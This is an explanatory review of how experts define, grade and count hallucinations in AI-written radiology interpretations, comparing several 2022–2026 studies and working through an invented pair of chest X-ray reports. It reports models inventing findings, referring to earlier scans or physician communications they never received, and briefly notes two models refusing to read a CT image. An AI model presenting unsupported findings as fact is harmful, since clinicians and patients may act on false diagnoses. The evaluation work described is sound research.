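# Hallucination in AI-generated imaging interpretations: how experts grade and count errors

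## AI-written imaging interpretations and how experts check them

A radiologist is a doctor who reads medical images, such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), and writes a report for the clinician who ordered the scan. AI systems now write about medical images too. An interpretation is anything a system writes about an imaging study, from a single observation to a full report. Some interpretations include content that the system's input doesn't support, such as pneumonia in a clear lung or a comparison with an earlier scan that the system never received. Researchers call such content hallucination, though they disagree about exactly what the word covers.

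Radiologists already receive AI drafts in large numbers. Starting from an AI draft made radiologists about 20% more efficient on CT and 31% on X-rays, according to Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, in an interview with Hall (2026), *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*. Her figures draw on eight million reports, but they come from a vendor and measure speed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also given at least two report drafters its "breakthrough device" designation, which is meant to speed up review. One is Aidoc's First Read for chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026), and the other is from Harrison.ai. The designation does not authorize sale. Harrison.ai's drafter is still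 investigational, and only 16% of breakthrough devices have ever won marketing authorization, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

Accuracy is harder to establish than speed. The radiologist Scott Adams warned that AI drafts often contain inaccuracies, many of them subtle, and that radiologists need to assess them, as Anderson reported in the Radiological Society of North America's meeting bulletin in November 2025. Automated scoring was a poor substitute for expert review in 2023, when researchers compared several scoring systems with six radiologists. The systems misinterpreted or overlooked clinical errors, some of them significant, according to Harvard Medical School's *How Good Is That AI-Penned Radiology Report?* Researchers still judge newer scoring tools against expert readers.

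### What a radiology report contains

Radiology reports follow a fairly fixed order, which the patient guide *How to Read Your Chest X-ray Report* illustrates. The type of exam is followed by the indication, or the reason for the scan. In the guide's example, the patient is a 64-year-old man with a history of lung cancer and a new persistent cough. The radiologist then lists any earlier scans used for comparison, since an old image can show whether an abnormality is new or has been there for years. A technical line on how the exam was done comes before the findings and the impression, which are the parts that matter most here.

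The findings section describes what the radiologist saw, area by area. Each clinical observation is one finding, and a finding can be negative. "No pneumothorax" means the radiologist looked for air around the lung and saw none. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Components of a Radiology Report* asks only for the pertinent positives and negatives, not a list of every normal structure. The patient guide explains that if a report doesn't mention an area, the radiologist usually looked and found no problem. So when AI text describes an abnormality that the radiologist's report doesn't mention, the abnormality is probably absent, but a grader can't be certain from the report alone.

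In the impression, the radiologist lists the most important findings and their likely explanation. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* calls for a specific diagnosis when possible and a differential diagnosis when appropriate. *All About Your Radiology Report* defines a differential diagnosis as the set of possible causes of what the radiologist saw. A hazy patch in the lung, for example, might be infection, fluid or a tumor, and the radiologist uses the patient's history to decide which of these to mention. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025) says that good clinical context lets a radiologist name a few likely and relevant causes instead of giving a textbook list. A differential can therefore be of little use even if it contains no false statements.

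### Systems that read images and systems that read text

For most of the past decade, AI for chest X-rays detected abnormalities and marked where they were. Some new products still do only that, including the DeepHealth software described in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). A detector's mistakes are easy to classify because it either flags something or does not. A vision-language model writes prose about an image, and it can be wrong in its descriptions, its comparisons or the degree of certainty it expresses.

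These models differ in how much information they receive. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on X-rays from 478 emergency patients at a Seoul hospital. For each patient, the models received one frontal X-ray, with no clinical history or earlier scan. Harrison.ai's drafter, by contrast, receives the current image along with earlier images, previous reports and the patient's history, so it may have grounds for calling a finding unchanged, whereas a model given only a single X-ray has none.

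Other systems are language models that work from text a radiologist has already written, not from images. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers, lists their realistic near-term uses as drafting impressions, moving narrative text into templates, summarizing comparison studies and making reports easier to read. For these systems, a hallucination is content that does not appear in the radiologist's source text.

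*Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026) tested a language model that moved existing reports into templates, which is a different task from interpreting images. Residents who checked the results flagged unsupported content in 5 of 513 X-ray reports (1.0%) and 6 of 407 CT reports (1.5%). Omission was a bigger problem. Among the 50 lowest-scoring reports of each kind, incomplete transcription was the main error in 31 X-ray and 32 CT reports, while hallucination was the main error in one X-ray and three CT reports. These checks do not measure whether the radiologist read the scan correctly. If the radiologist missed a nodule, a faithful rewrite misses it too and passes the check. A low rate for a text-only system is therefore no evidence about systems that read images, although both kinds of figure are called "hallucination rates in radiology."

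### How an interpretation goes wrong

A false positive is an abnormality that the text reports but the patient does not have. In one of Lim and colleagues' cases, a 35-year-old man had fluid around the left lung and the heart, and the model MedVersa also reported a pneumothorax that he did not have. A reported finding is called fabricated when experts looking at the image say it is absent. When graders have only a radiologist's report to compare with, they can say only that the finding is unsupported, because it may still be true.

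An omission is a finding that appears in the reference, meaning whatever the graders check the AI text against, but not in the AI text. The model Lingshu missed all nine pneumothoraces in the Seoul sample. *Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging* separates radiologists' perceptual errors, where they do not see the abnormality, from their cognitive errors, where they see it but misread it. Graders usually cannot make this distinction for AI errors because they have only the finished text.

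Models also report real findings with wrong details, most often the side, size or severity. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, a study of the report-writing model RadVLM, points out that putting a pneumothorax or a fluid collection on the wrong side can lead to an intervention on the wrong side of the chest. Other errors involve information from outside the image. In the Seoul study, models referred to earlier scans they had never received, and MedVersa once mentioned a communication with a physician that it had no way of knowing about.

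Human reports contain errors too, and a count of AI errors is hard to interpret without that baseline. *RadCLARE*, a paper on automated error detection, cites estimates of 3–5% for radiologists' average daily error rate, and up to 10–15% for US reports overall. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists rated each original report and each draft by the model MAIRA-X. They found sentence errors in 11.0% of the originals and 12.3% of the drafts, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty.

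Errors in AI-written interpretations are hard to catch because the prose is so good. Lim and colleagues had graders score clarity of language separately from diagnostic quality. The graders rated Lingshu's language good or excellent in 88.0% of assessments, compared with 78.1% for the radiologists' own reports, which had a median length of five words. Yet they found an unacceptable, clinically significant disagreement in 43.0% of Lingshu's assessments and only 13.9% of the radiologists', so readers could not judge a report's accuracy by how well it was written.

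The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent text makes doctors more likely to accept a mistake, but found no study that had tested this directly. It describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside a category suggestion that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestion was only a category, so automation bias can occur without fluent text. An expert who checks an AI report only by reading it through is exposed to the same bias.

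### RADPEER, the human precedent

Radiologists were grading one another's reports before AI wrote any. The best-known American scheme is RADPEER, a peer-review program of the American College of Radiology. It piggybacks on ordinary work: a radiologist reading a new scan looks at the patient's earlier images of the same area and scores the report that a colleague wrote on them. The American College of Radiology's *RADPEER Instructions and FAQ* gives three scores:

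- 1: the reviewer agrees with the original interpretation.
- 2: an understandable miss, a discrepancy in a call that radiologists would not ordinarily get right.
- 3: a discrepancy in a call that radiologists should get right most of the time. Lim and colleagues call this an unacceptable miss.

A reviewer who gives a 2 or a 3 can add "a" if the discrepancy is unlikely to be clinically significant or "b" if it is likely to be, so 3b is the worst score. Scores of 2b, 3a and 3b go to a department chair, medical director or quality committee before submission. The American College of Radiology has set no benchmark for a good score. It has announced a successor to RADPEER, called RADPEER QI, for the summer of 2026, which will add shared learning from cases, according to the College's *RADPEER* page.

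Lim and colleagues applied the scale to AI-written reports. Three thoracic radiologists saw each patient's X-ray with six reports in random order, five from models and one from the radiologist on duty, without knowing the source of each. One expert's grading of one report counts as one read, so 478 patients gave 1,434 reads per source. The share of reads graded 3b was 5.3% for the model AIRead, 13.9% for the on-duty radiologists, 16.8% for the model MedGemma, and between 24.5% and 43.0% for the other three models.

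AIRead's lead over the radiologists deserves some caution. Soombit.ai, the company behind the model, is listed among the authors' affiliations, and a national doctors' strike had overloaded the radiologists during part of the study period. However, some radiologists may have seen the patient's CT before finalizing their reports, which would have given them an advantage.

RADPEER has two weaknesses as a tool for counting hallucinations. First, reviewers apply it inconsistently. A study by Bender and colleagues, covered by Health Imaging, found marked variability among radiologists scoring known discrepancies on an older four-point version of the scale. Second, it gives a whole report a single score, so a 3b does not show whether the report invented a disease or missed one, or how many times. MedGemma benefited from this single score. Its reports had a median length of 275 words and tended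 to list possibilities. When a large pneumothorax had clearly compressed a lung, MedGemma suggested that the compressed tissue could be a mass or tumor, infection, fluid, or consolidation. Lim and colleagues observe that this exhaustive style did well on RADPEER but made the reports harder to read.

### A constructed pair of reports

The two short reports below show how to count errors one by one. Both are invented and do not come from a real patient or AI system. The first is the reference, in this case a radiologist's report, and the second is the candidate, the report to be graded.

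> Reference: "Small left pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly. No pneumothorax."
>
> Candidate: "Moderate right pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly. Right lower lobe pneumonia. Unchanged from the prior film."

A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall, according to the World Health Organization definitions reproduced in *Chest radiograph reading panel performance in a Bangladesh pneumococcal vaccine effectiveness study*. "Small" and "moderate" describe the amount of fluid, and "left" and "right" refer to the patient's left and right. Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart. A normal heart spans less than half the width of the chest on a chest X-ray, the criterion in *Chest X-ray Features in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patients in Nigeria*. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall. It can collapse the lung, and the College's practice parameter lists it among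 findings that may need immediate action.

Pneumonia is an infection of the lung, and the right lower lobe is the lowest of the right lung's three sections. An X-ray shows a pale patch, and "pneumonia" is a diagnosis drawn from it, but radiologists often write down the diagnosis directly. "Film" is an old word for an X-ray image, so the candidate's last sentence contains two claims, that an earlier X-ray exists and that it looked the same.

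To evaluate a system's reports, the organizers first decide what counts as a hallucination, then choose the reference, the prompts and what the graders may see. The graders sort errors into categories, match the AI report's findings to those in the reference, judge any diagnoses and grade how much each error matters clinically. The organizers also measure how closely the graders agree. The last step is to calculate the hallucination rate by dividing the number of hallucinations by a stated unit, such as the number of reports or findings.

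## Deciding what counts as a hallucination

Two teams of radiologists published hallucination rates for image-reading AI in 2026. In Seoul, Lim and colleagues found hallucinations in 0.3% to 17.4% of reads, depending on the model. In Aachen, Germany, von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues found them in 74.4% of assessments (*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, 2026). The teams tested different models on different images, and they also defined "hallucination" differently. An invented pneumothorax counted as a hallucination under the Aachen definition but not under the Seoul one.

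### Claims that a single X-ray cannot support

Lim and colleagues, whose models received only a single frontal chest X-ray, defined a hallucination as information that nobody could derive from that image, such as a reference to a side view, the patient's history or an earlier scan. The definition also covered measurements. They explain in their supplement that the models had no information about the image's scale, so the models had no basis for stating a size or distance.

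A frontal X-ray can show a pneumothorax, so a model that wrongly reports one has produced a false positive, not a hallucination. In its example cases, the paper marks false positives in red and hallucinations in yellow. For one patient, it marks MedVersa's invented pneumothorax in red and Lingshu's comparison with a nonexistent earlier scan in yellow. Lingshu also reported a breathing tube in a 66-year-old woman whose X-ray every reader considered normal. Under the Seoul definition, this is a false positive because an X-ray can show a tube, though most people would call it a hallucination.

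The table sets the hallucination rates beside the share of reads with the worst RADPEER grade, 3b.

| Who wrote the report | Reads with a hallucination | Reads graded 3b |
|---|---|---|
| On-duty radiologists | 0.1% | 13.9% |
| AIRead | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| MedGemma | 5.4% | 16.8% |
| Lingshu | 11.0% | 43.0% |
| MedVersa | 12.3% | 25.9% |
| MAIRA-2 | 17.4% | 24.5% |

The models rank differently in the two columns. MAIRA-2 hallucinated most often, but Lingshu had by far the most serious disagreements. The radiologists almost never hallucinated, yet about one in seven reads of their reports got a 3b.

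The radiologists' near-zero hallucination rate is partly a product of the study's design. Radiologists often have earlier scans and a patient history, and mention them in their reports. The team excluded 19 patients whose original reports compared the X-ray with an earlier one, and two whose reports relied heavily on clinical information. For the hallucination count, it also excluded three patients whose reports contained measurements. These exclusions were reasonable, since such statements are legitimate when a radiologist makes them, but they removed most of the statements that readers could have marked as hallucinations.

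The lowest rates are also close to the rate at which readers might mark hallucinations by mistake. The radiologists' reports received one hallucination mark in 1,425 reads, which the authors attribute to a reader marking an ordinary false positive. AIRead's reports received four. The agreement statistics in the supplement imply that these were on four different reports, and that only one of the three readers marked a hallucination in each.

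MAIRA-2, at the other end of the range, was at a disadvantage because Microsoft Research built it to use side views, earlier studies and the reason for the exam along with the frontal X-ray, but the Seoul team left those fields blank. AIRead's developers designed it for frontal X-rays alone. Some of the gap between 17.4% and 0.3% may reflect how well each model's design suited the test.

The study's comparison with same-day CT suggests how much the Seoul definition leaves out. CT showed no lung opacity (a hazy or solid patch in the lung) in 221 patients. AIRead's reports described an opacity in 65 of them (29%), and the on-duty radiologists' reports did so in 33 (15%). Not all of these would count as fabricated findings, because an X-ray can look hazy where CT shows nothing, and the program the team used to extract findings from the reports could have introduced errors. Even so, AIRead's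 hallucination rate would have been many times higher than 0.3% if the team had counted false findings. Only the definition can account for this difference, since the models, patients and reports are the same.

The definition matters all the more because both senior authors own shares in Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead. One is the company's chief technical officer and the other its medical director, according to the disclosure in the preprint by Lim and colleagues. An author with no ties to the company controlled the data and ran the analysis, and the readers graded the reports blind. But the preprint also credits the two senior authors with primary roles in the study's concept and methods, which include the choice of definition. Nothing suggests that they chose it to favor AIRead, but a buyer should still not take 0.3% as the share of AIRead reports that contain something false.

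### Findings that are not in the image

Von der Stück and colleagues started with 60 X-rays, 60 CT scans and 60 MRI scans with established diagnoses. Most models could accept only one image or a few, so two radiologists picked the single image from each study that showed the problem most clearly. Between December 2024 and March 2025, the team showed the 180 images to seven models: OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 and Vision AI, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Perplexity AI, LLaVA-1.6 and the biomedical model LLaVA-Med. Each model interpreted each image twice, once without clinical information and once with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, for a total of 2,520 assessments. These models are now well out of date.

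Two board-certified radiologists looked for two types of hallucination. A fabrication was a reported finding that was clearly absent from the image, as when ChatGPT-4o described a compression fracture in a normal spine. A misidentification was a mistake about the type of scan or the body part, as when the same model identified the knee in a CT scan as an elbow. A whole answer counted as hallucinated if it contained at least one mistake of either type.

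By this standard, 1,875 of the 2,520 assessments (74.4%) contained a hallucination. Gemini 2.0 had the lowest rate (51.7%) and Perplexity AI the highest (82.8%). Only 117 assessments (4.6%) contained misidentifications, so nearly all of the total comes from fabricated findings, which the Seoul definition excludes.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports the hallucination rate without clinical information as 83.5% (1,026/1,260), but that fraction equals 81.4%. The counts for the seven models add up to 1,026, so the percentage is probably wrong. The paper also gives 1,875 as both the number of assessments with any hallucination and the number with a fabrication. Both can be right only if every assessment with a misidentification also had a fabrication. But Claude and Perplexity each refused to interpret one CT image in both rounds, and the team recorded those refusals as misidentifications.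 A refusal contains no finding, so the two totals should differ by at least four. This barely affects the rate, but it is odd to count a refusal as a hallucination.

The effect of clinical information is harder to judge because the two prompts also differed in other ways. The rate fell from 81.4% to 67.4% when the models received clinical information, and the authors attribute the drop to the added context. Without it, the models got only the question "What is the most likely diagnosis?" The longer prompt also named the type of scan, which a model could otherwise get wrong. It also included a question about which imaging finding had led to the diagnosis, which could lead a model to describe something that might not be there. These changes could push the rate in opposite directions.

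The Aachen definition also has a gray area between a false finding and a wrong diagnosis, and the models named the right diagnosis in only 17.3% of assessments. A model that diagnoses a compression fracture in a normal spine has made both errors, but a model that mistakes one lung disease for another may have described the image correctly and drawn the wrong conclusion. When an answer gives little more than a diagnosis, graders have to decide whether it implies a finding.

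### The constructed reports under both definitions

The constructed pair of reports shows how little the two definitions overlap. The reference reads "Small left pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly. No pneumothorax." Suppose a model wrote the candidate report from one frontal X-ray, and experts who looked at the image agreed with the reference.

| Sentence in the candidate report | Lim and colleagues | von der Stück and colleagues |
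|---|---|---|
| Moderate right pleural effusion. | False positive | Hallucination |
| Mild cardiomegaly. | Correct | Correct |
| Right lower lobe pneumonia. | False positive | Hallucination |
| Unchanged from the prior film. | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |

"Moderate" is not a hallucination under the Seoul definition because it is a rough grade, not a measurement. The "prior film" is not a hallucination under the Aachen definition because it is neither an imaging finding nor a mistake about the type of scan or body part. The candidate report's omission of the effusion on the left is not a hallucination under either definition.

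Both teams would find a hallucination in this report, but in different sentences. The Seoul team would count only the last sentence, which compares the X-ray with one that the model never saw. The Aachen team would count only the effusion, which the report puts on the wrong side of the chest, and the pneumonia, which the report adds. Either team could therefore count zero hallucinations in a report that still contained the errors the other team counts.

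The Seoul result also depends on what the model received. If it had been given an earlier X-ray, "unchanged" would be an ordinary claim that a reader could check.

### Omissions

Some researchers count missing findings as hallucinations. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) lists eight categories of hallucination, including fabrications, omissions, wrong locations, wrong severity, faulty reasoning and self-contradiction. Wang and Li collected 15,408 answers by asking six models three kinds of question about 856 chest X-rays. A program that looked for fabrications and omissions found at least one in between 61.9% and 82.3% of answers, depending on the model. The program compared the answers with labels that other software had extracted from radiologists' reports, so a "fabrication" in this study is only a finding that the labels don't support.

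The study counted omissions as hallucinations, which is a very broad use of the term. Omissions made up 30.2% of the 44,888 errors it counted, and 57.6% of those made by BiomedCLIP, the model with the lowest hallucination rate. BiomedCLIP reports findings from a fixed list when they match the image closely enough, rather than writing free text.

Counting omissions as hallucinations also has a practical drawback, because a single rate then hides any trade-off between omissions and fabrications. When Wang and Li combined the answers of all six models, fabrications fell by up to 84.8%, but omissions rose. A hospital might welcome or reject that trade-off, depending on what it wants the system for.

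The literature does not always define hallucination consistently. The review *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) defines a hallucination as output that is coherent but not supported by the image or the patient's clinical context, yet it also lists missed findings as hallucinations. Leaving a nodule out of a report is a serious error, but it doesn't fit that definition, which covers only what the model wrote.

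### Plausibility

*Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), written by FDA researchers, instead defines hallucinations as plausible errors, ones that could fool someone. A hallucination can be impactful, meaning that it makes the device perform worse at its task, or benign. Obvious errors that users can trace to a known fault of the device are not hallucinations.

They argue that clinicians recognize conventional imaging faults and can work around them, but that this experience doesn't help them catch a plausible error. An AI system could therefore lead to worse outcomes for patients even if it made fewer harmful errors than the device it replaced.

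Plausibility depends on the reader. A radiologist would notice at once that a report on a knee scan describes an elbow, but a patient might not. Granstedt and colleagues would therefore probably not count this error as a hallucination if the user were a radiologist, although the Aachen team did. The FDA researchers accept that plausibility varies by reader and leave the threshold to be set for each task and type of user. They do not say where it should lie for any particular task, so graders who adopt this definition have to decide that first.

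The Aachen data suggest that a plausibility test would remove few fabricated findings. Von der Stück and colleagues judged whether the findings a model described fit its own diagnosis, whether or not they were present in the image. Gemini 2.0's descriptions fit in 172 of 180 cases. With clinical information, Gemini also hallucinated in 78 of 180 cases, so at least 70 of those hallucinated answers must have included a description that fit the diagnosis. Internal consistency is only one part of plausibility, but it is the part a clinician can check without looking at the image.

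### Misunderstood questions and hedged answers

An early study of GPT-4 separated false information from misunderstanding. Siepmann, Huppertz and colleagues (2024), in *The virtual reference radiologist*, asked six radiology residents to diagnose 40 cases, first alone and then with GPT-4 available for questions. GPT-4 could not see the images, so the residents described them in words. Four radiologists then reviewed its 309 responses and looked for three problems:

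- Hallucination: a response that seemed correct but made no sense in light of common radiology knowledge, or that conflicted with information in the question.
- Misinterpretation: GPT-4 misunderstood the question, or its response was misleading in context or irrelevant.
- Clarification: GPT-4 did not understand the question, and the resident had to rephrase it.

They found 23 hallucinations (7.4%), two misinterpretations (0.6%) and no clarifications. In one hallucination, GPT-4 described dual-energy CT as a special MRI technique. In another, a resident gave a liver lesion's density as 20 to 30 Hounsfield units, the scale used for CT, and GPT-4 suggested a fatty tumor, although fat measures roughly −120 to −90.

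The categories were hard to separate. When a resident asked about newborns with non-bilious vomiting (vomit without bile), GPT-4 listed causes without accounting for the word "non-bilious." The graders called this a hallucination, but it could as easily be classed as a misunderstood question. They also counted an answer about the arteries of the leg as a hallucination partly because it omitted one.

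Four researchers worked on both this study and the 2026 Aachen study, yet the two hallucination rates differ by a factor of ten. The studies checked different things, so the difference is not evidence that the technology got worse. In the earlier study, only the residents looked at the images, and the radiologists checked text against medical knowledge and the question. In the later one, the radiologists checked the models' own descriptions against the images.

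Graders need to decide how to count hedged findings before they start. If a model writes that a patch "could be a mass, infection or fluid," and it is none of these, a grader might count three fabricated findings, one or none. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, a general benchmark for image descriptions, discusses phrases such as "possibly" and "it might be" in its instructions to annotators. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) shows that the rule for counting hedged findings can change a result. It re-examined a benchmark based on 30 chest X-ray studies, whose original analysis had treated a model's uncertain findings as not reported. For one family of models, treating them as reported reversed the direction of the difference between two prompts. The sample is small, and the audit does not say which treatment is clinically correct.

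### False content in images

Researchers also use "hallucination" for false content in medical images that AI has generated or altered. The position paper *DREAM* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2025) discusses it in nuclear medicine, where scanners record a radioactive tracer inside the body. AI can remove noise from these scans, correct them, or produce one type of scan from another, but it may also add a lesion that the patient does not have. In one example, a brain scan that AI generated from an MRI showed false tracer uptake that could lead to a misdiagnosis of Alzheimer's disease.

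Xia and colleagues recommend defining hallucinations narrowly, as abnormalities or artifacts that look realistic and highly plausible but are false when compared with a reference scan. They exclude lesions that the AI has erased, as well as uniform shifts in intensity, which they treat as general errors. Their survey of earlier work shows that researchers disagree, as they do with text, about whether to count removed structures as well as added ones and whether the false content must look realistic. Some include dreamlike images that are obviously unreal.

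A hallucination in an image can make a report wrong even when the text describes that image accurately. Granstedt and colleagues show a CT image that an AI model had sharpened from a low-resolution version. The sharpened image contains two false loops of bowel, which a viewer can identify only by comparing it with the original. If a report-writing model described those loops, its text would match the image it was given. Graders using the Aachen definition would find nothing wrong, although the report would be false about the patient. Anyone who evaluates reports on AI-enhanced scans therefore also needs the original scans.

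Reviews sometimes mix up the two meanings of hallucination. Alshahrani and Behzad, for example, describe DREAM as a taxonomy for nuclear medicine reporting that includes errors in reported tracer measurements. But the DREAM paper is about generated images and explicitly excludes consistent errors of quantity.

### The case for a narrow or a broad definition

The narrow definition is older than the Seoul study. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, used "hallucinated" to describe references to earlier reports that did not exist. They rewrote a large public collection of chest X-ray reports to remove such references, then retrained a report-writing model on the edited reports.

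*Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) gives a good reason to start with references to earlier reports. Experts often disagree about which abnormalities an X-ray shows, so it can be hard to establish that a model has invented one, but checking whether the model received an earlier report doesn't require interpreting an image.

The Seoul readers' marks support this argument. Lim and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.671 for hallucinations and 0.389 for RADPEER grade 3b. This advantage disappeared for MedGemma, where kappa for hallucinations was 0.190. MedGemma sometimes inferred medical information, and the readers may have disagreed about how much could be inferred from an X-ray. Even a narrow definition needs worked examples for such cases.

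The main argument against the narrow definition is that developers can eliminate this kind of hallucination without making their models any better at reading images. In the 2023 study, a text-matching program found references to earlier reports in 43.0% of the generated reports. The researchers removed such sentences from the training reports and retrained the model. The references fell by 99.8%, but the model's clinical accuracy score got 4.0% worse. A customer who saw only the hallucination rate would think the model had improved.

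A broad definition better matches what doctors and patients worry about, since a false pneumothorax can lead to treatment but a false "unchanged" often will not. It can also include everything the narrow one does. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) defines a hallucination as content with facts that the image does not support. By its rules, "a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the photo could show any tropical beach, but "a street in Paris" is fine if the Eiffel Tower is visible. In the constructed report, the wrong effusion, the pneumonia and the prior film would all count as hallucinations under this definition.

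A broad definition counts ordinary misreadings as hallucinations, and people misread images too. Few would say that the Seoul radiologists hallucinated when they reported a lung opacity that CT did not confirm. An AI's hallucination rate under a broad definition therefore means little without a rate for radiologists under the same definition. Von der Stück and colleagues did not have radiologists interpret the same 180 images, so it is unclear how much of their 74.4% rate is due to the difficulty of working from a single image.

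Evaluators do not have to choose which errors count as hallucinations, because their graders can mark claims about missing inputs, fabricated findings and omissions separately. Anyone who wants a total can add up the counts later, but no one can recover the separate counts from a total. For example, readers cannot tell from the Aachen total how many of the answers also referred to an earlier scan, because the graders were not looking for that.

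## Setting up the reading: references, prompts and blinding

Before grading starts, the organizers choose a reference, the texts to grade, the model's input, its prompt and the readers. Each choice can raise or lower the hallucination rate even if the model stays the same.

### Choosing the reference

In the constructed pair of reports, the candidate includes a right lower lobe pneumonia that is absent from the reference. The kind of reference determines what graders can conclude from this difference.

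| Reference | What graders can conclude about the pneumonia | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist's report | It is unsupported, but it may be there | Anything the radiologist overlooked or left out |
| The images, read by experts | It is fabricated if the experts see no sign of it | Disease that the scan does not show, or that the experts misread |
| A same-day CT | It is probably false if CT shows a clear lung | Whether anyone could have known this from the X-ray |
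| A confirmed diagnosis | It is in doubt if doctors confirmed a different illness | False findings that have no bearing on the diagnosis |

Radiologists' reports are the easiest reference to obtain because almost every archived scan comes with one. But a finding missing from the report may still be present on the scan. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, compared reports from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, with what radiologists saw when they annotated the images. The reports left out 14 of the 32 enlarged hearts the radiologists saw (44%), 21 of 55 cases of atelectasis, or partly collapsed lung (38%), and 16 of 142 pleural effusions (11%).

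Many of these omissions are not mistakes. A radiologist checking a tube's position on an intensive care X-ray may not bother to mention a mildly enlarged heart.

The more important figure for a hallucination count is how often a finding is present when the report does not mention it. The radiologists saw an effusion in 16 of the 81 studies (20%) whose reports did not mention one. If a model correctly reported all 16, grading against the reports would count them as unsupported findings. Omissions were less misleading for heart enlargement, which was present in only 14 of the 195 studies (7%) whose reports did not mention it. Grading against reports is therefore fairer for some findings than for others.

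Even an explicit "no effusion" in a report can conflict with an expert's reading. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026) compared knee MRI reports with expert labels for 58 studies. A model that read the images agreed with the experts better than the reports did on several findings, with the largest gap for joint fluid. Omission cannot be the main reason for that gap, because 88% of the reports mention joint fluid. Many describe it as absent, which suggests that the reporting radiologists and the experts had different thresholds for how much fluid counts as an effusion.

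There are two ways to handle findings that a reference report doesn't mention. *CLEAR* (2025), a framework for comparing reports, has radiologists label each condition and then record separately whether the report mentions it. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) more simply treats unmentioned findings as absent, so any abnormality found only in the candidate report is an error. This works reasonably well for comparing systems against the same references, but it counts findings that the reference doesn't support, which aren't necessarily fabricated.

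Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) point out in *RadRef* that comparing the candidate with the reference cannot reveal a finding that both leave out.

The reference's style also affects scoring, at least when it is automated. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite reference reports in other styles without changing their clinical meaning, then scored nine report-writing models against both versions. When they condensed the normal findings in one collection's references, the top model on one score fell to second and the third-ranked model rose to first. Human graders probably cope better with differences in style, but they too can rule out more with a reference that lists each normal structure than with one that contains only "No acute cardiothoracic abnormality."

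Experts who grade against the images do not depend on what an earlier radiologist chose to write, but they disagree with each other. Schwartz and colleagues had two radiologists check 200 chest X-ray reports against the images. The reliability of a single reader's error count was only 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Graders may also accept errors in the text they are grading, as radiologists did with wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment. They would reduce that risk by writing down their own findings before opening the AI report.

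A better scan settles some of these disagreements, but it can also show abnormalities that an X-ray can't. In the Seoul study by Lim and colleagues, the radiologists' X-ray reports mentioned 87 of the 202 pleural effusions that same-day CT showed, and none of the 59 pericardial effusions (fluid around the heart). Some of the missed effusions were probably impossible to see on the X-ray. CT also showed subtle haziness in both lungs of the 66-year-old woman whose X-ray every reader considered normal. A report of "normal" would accurately describe her X-ray, even though her lungs were abnormal. CT is therefore more useful for checking abnormalities that a model reports than for counting the ones it omits.

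Using CT also limits which patients and findings an evaluation can cover. The Seoul team could include only patients who had a CT on the same day, and its radiologists checked each CT for 15 predefined abnormalities. A broken rib was not on the list, so the CT review could not show whether a model had invented one.

A confirmed diagnosis is the right reference for judging a model's diagnosis, but not the rest of what it wrote, because a model can correctly identify a brain tumor and invent a hemorrhage beside it. The Aachen team had established diagnoses for all its cases, but its radiologists still had to look at the images to find fabrications. The images are therefore the best main reference for fabricated findings, with the original report and any better available scan used to resolve doubtful cases.

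### Choosing the texts

Only real model output can show how often a system hallucinates, and the result applies only to the version, input and prompt tested. The number of errors in these texts isn't known in advance, so organizers can't tell how many the graders missed. Adding radiologists' reports on the same images at least provides a baseline. Schwartz and colleagues paired the radiologist's report on each of 100 X-rays with one from the model MAIRA-2 or LLaVA-Rad.

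Some well-known test sets contain no AI-written reports. In ReXVal, which researchers use to test automated scores, the 200 candidates are radiologists' reports about other patients, chosen because they scored well against the reference on automated measures. Their "false findings" are therefore true of another patient's scan. Researchers can use such reports to test whether a scoring method ranks reports as radiologists would, but not to measure how often AI invents findings or which ones it invents.

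The third option is to plant errors. For the test set MetricEval-BodyCT, Corbière and colleagues had a language model write three versions of each of 100 CT reports, with zero to seven planted errors in each version. The versions of a report share a style and length, so a grader who marks one lower than another is responding to its content. The organizers can also compare the graders' error counts with the number planted.

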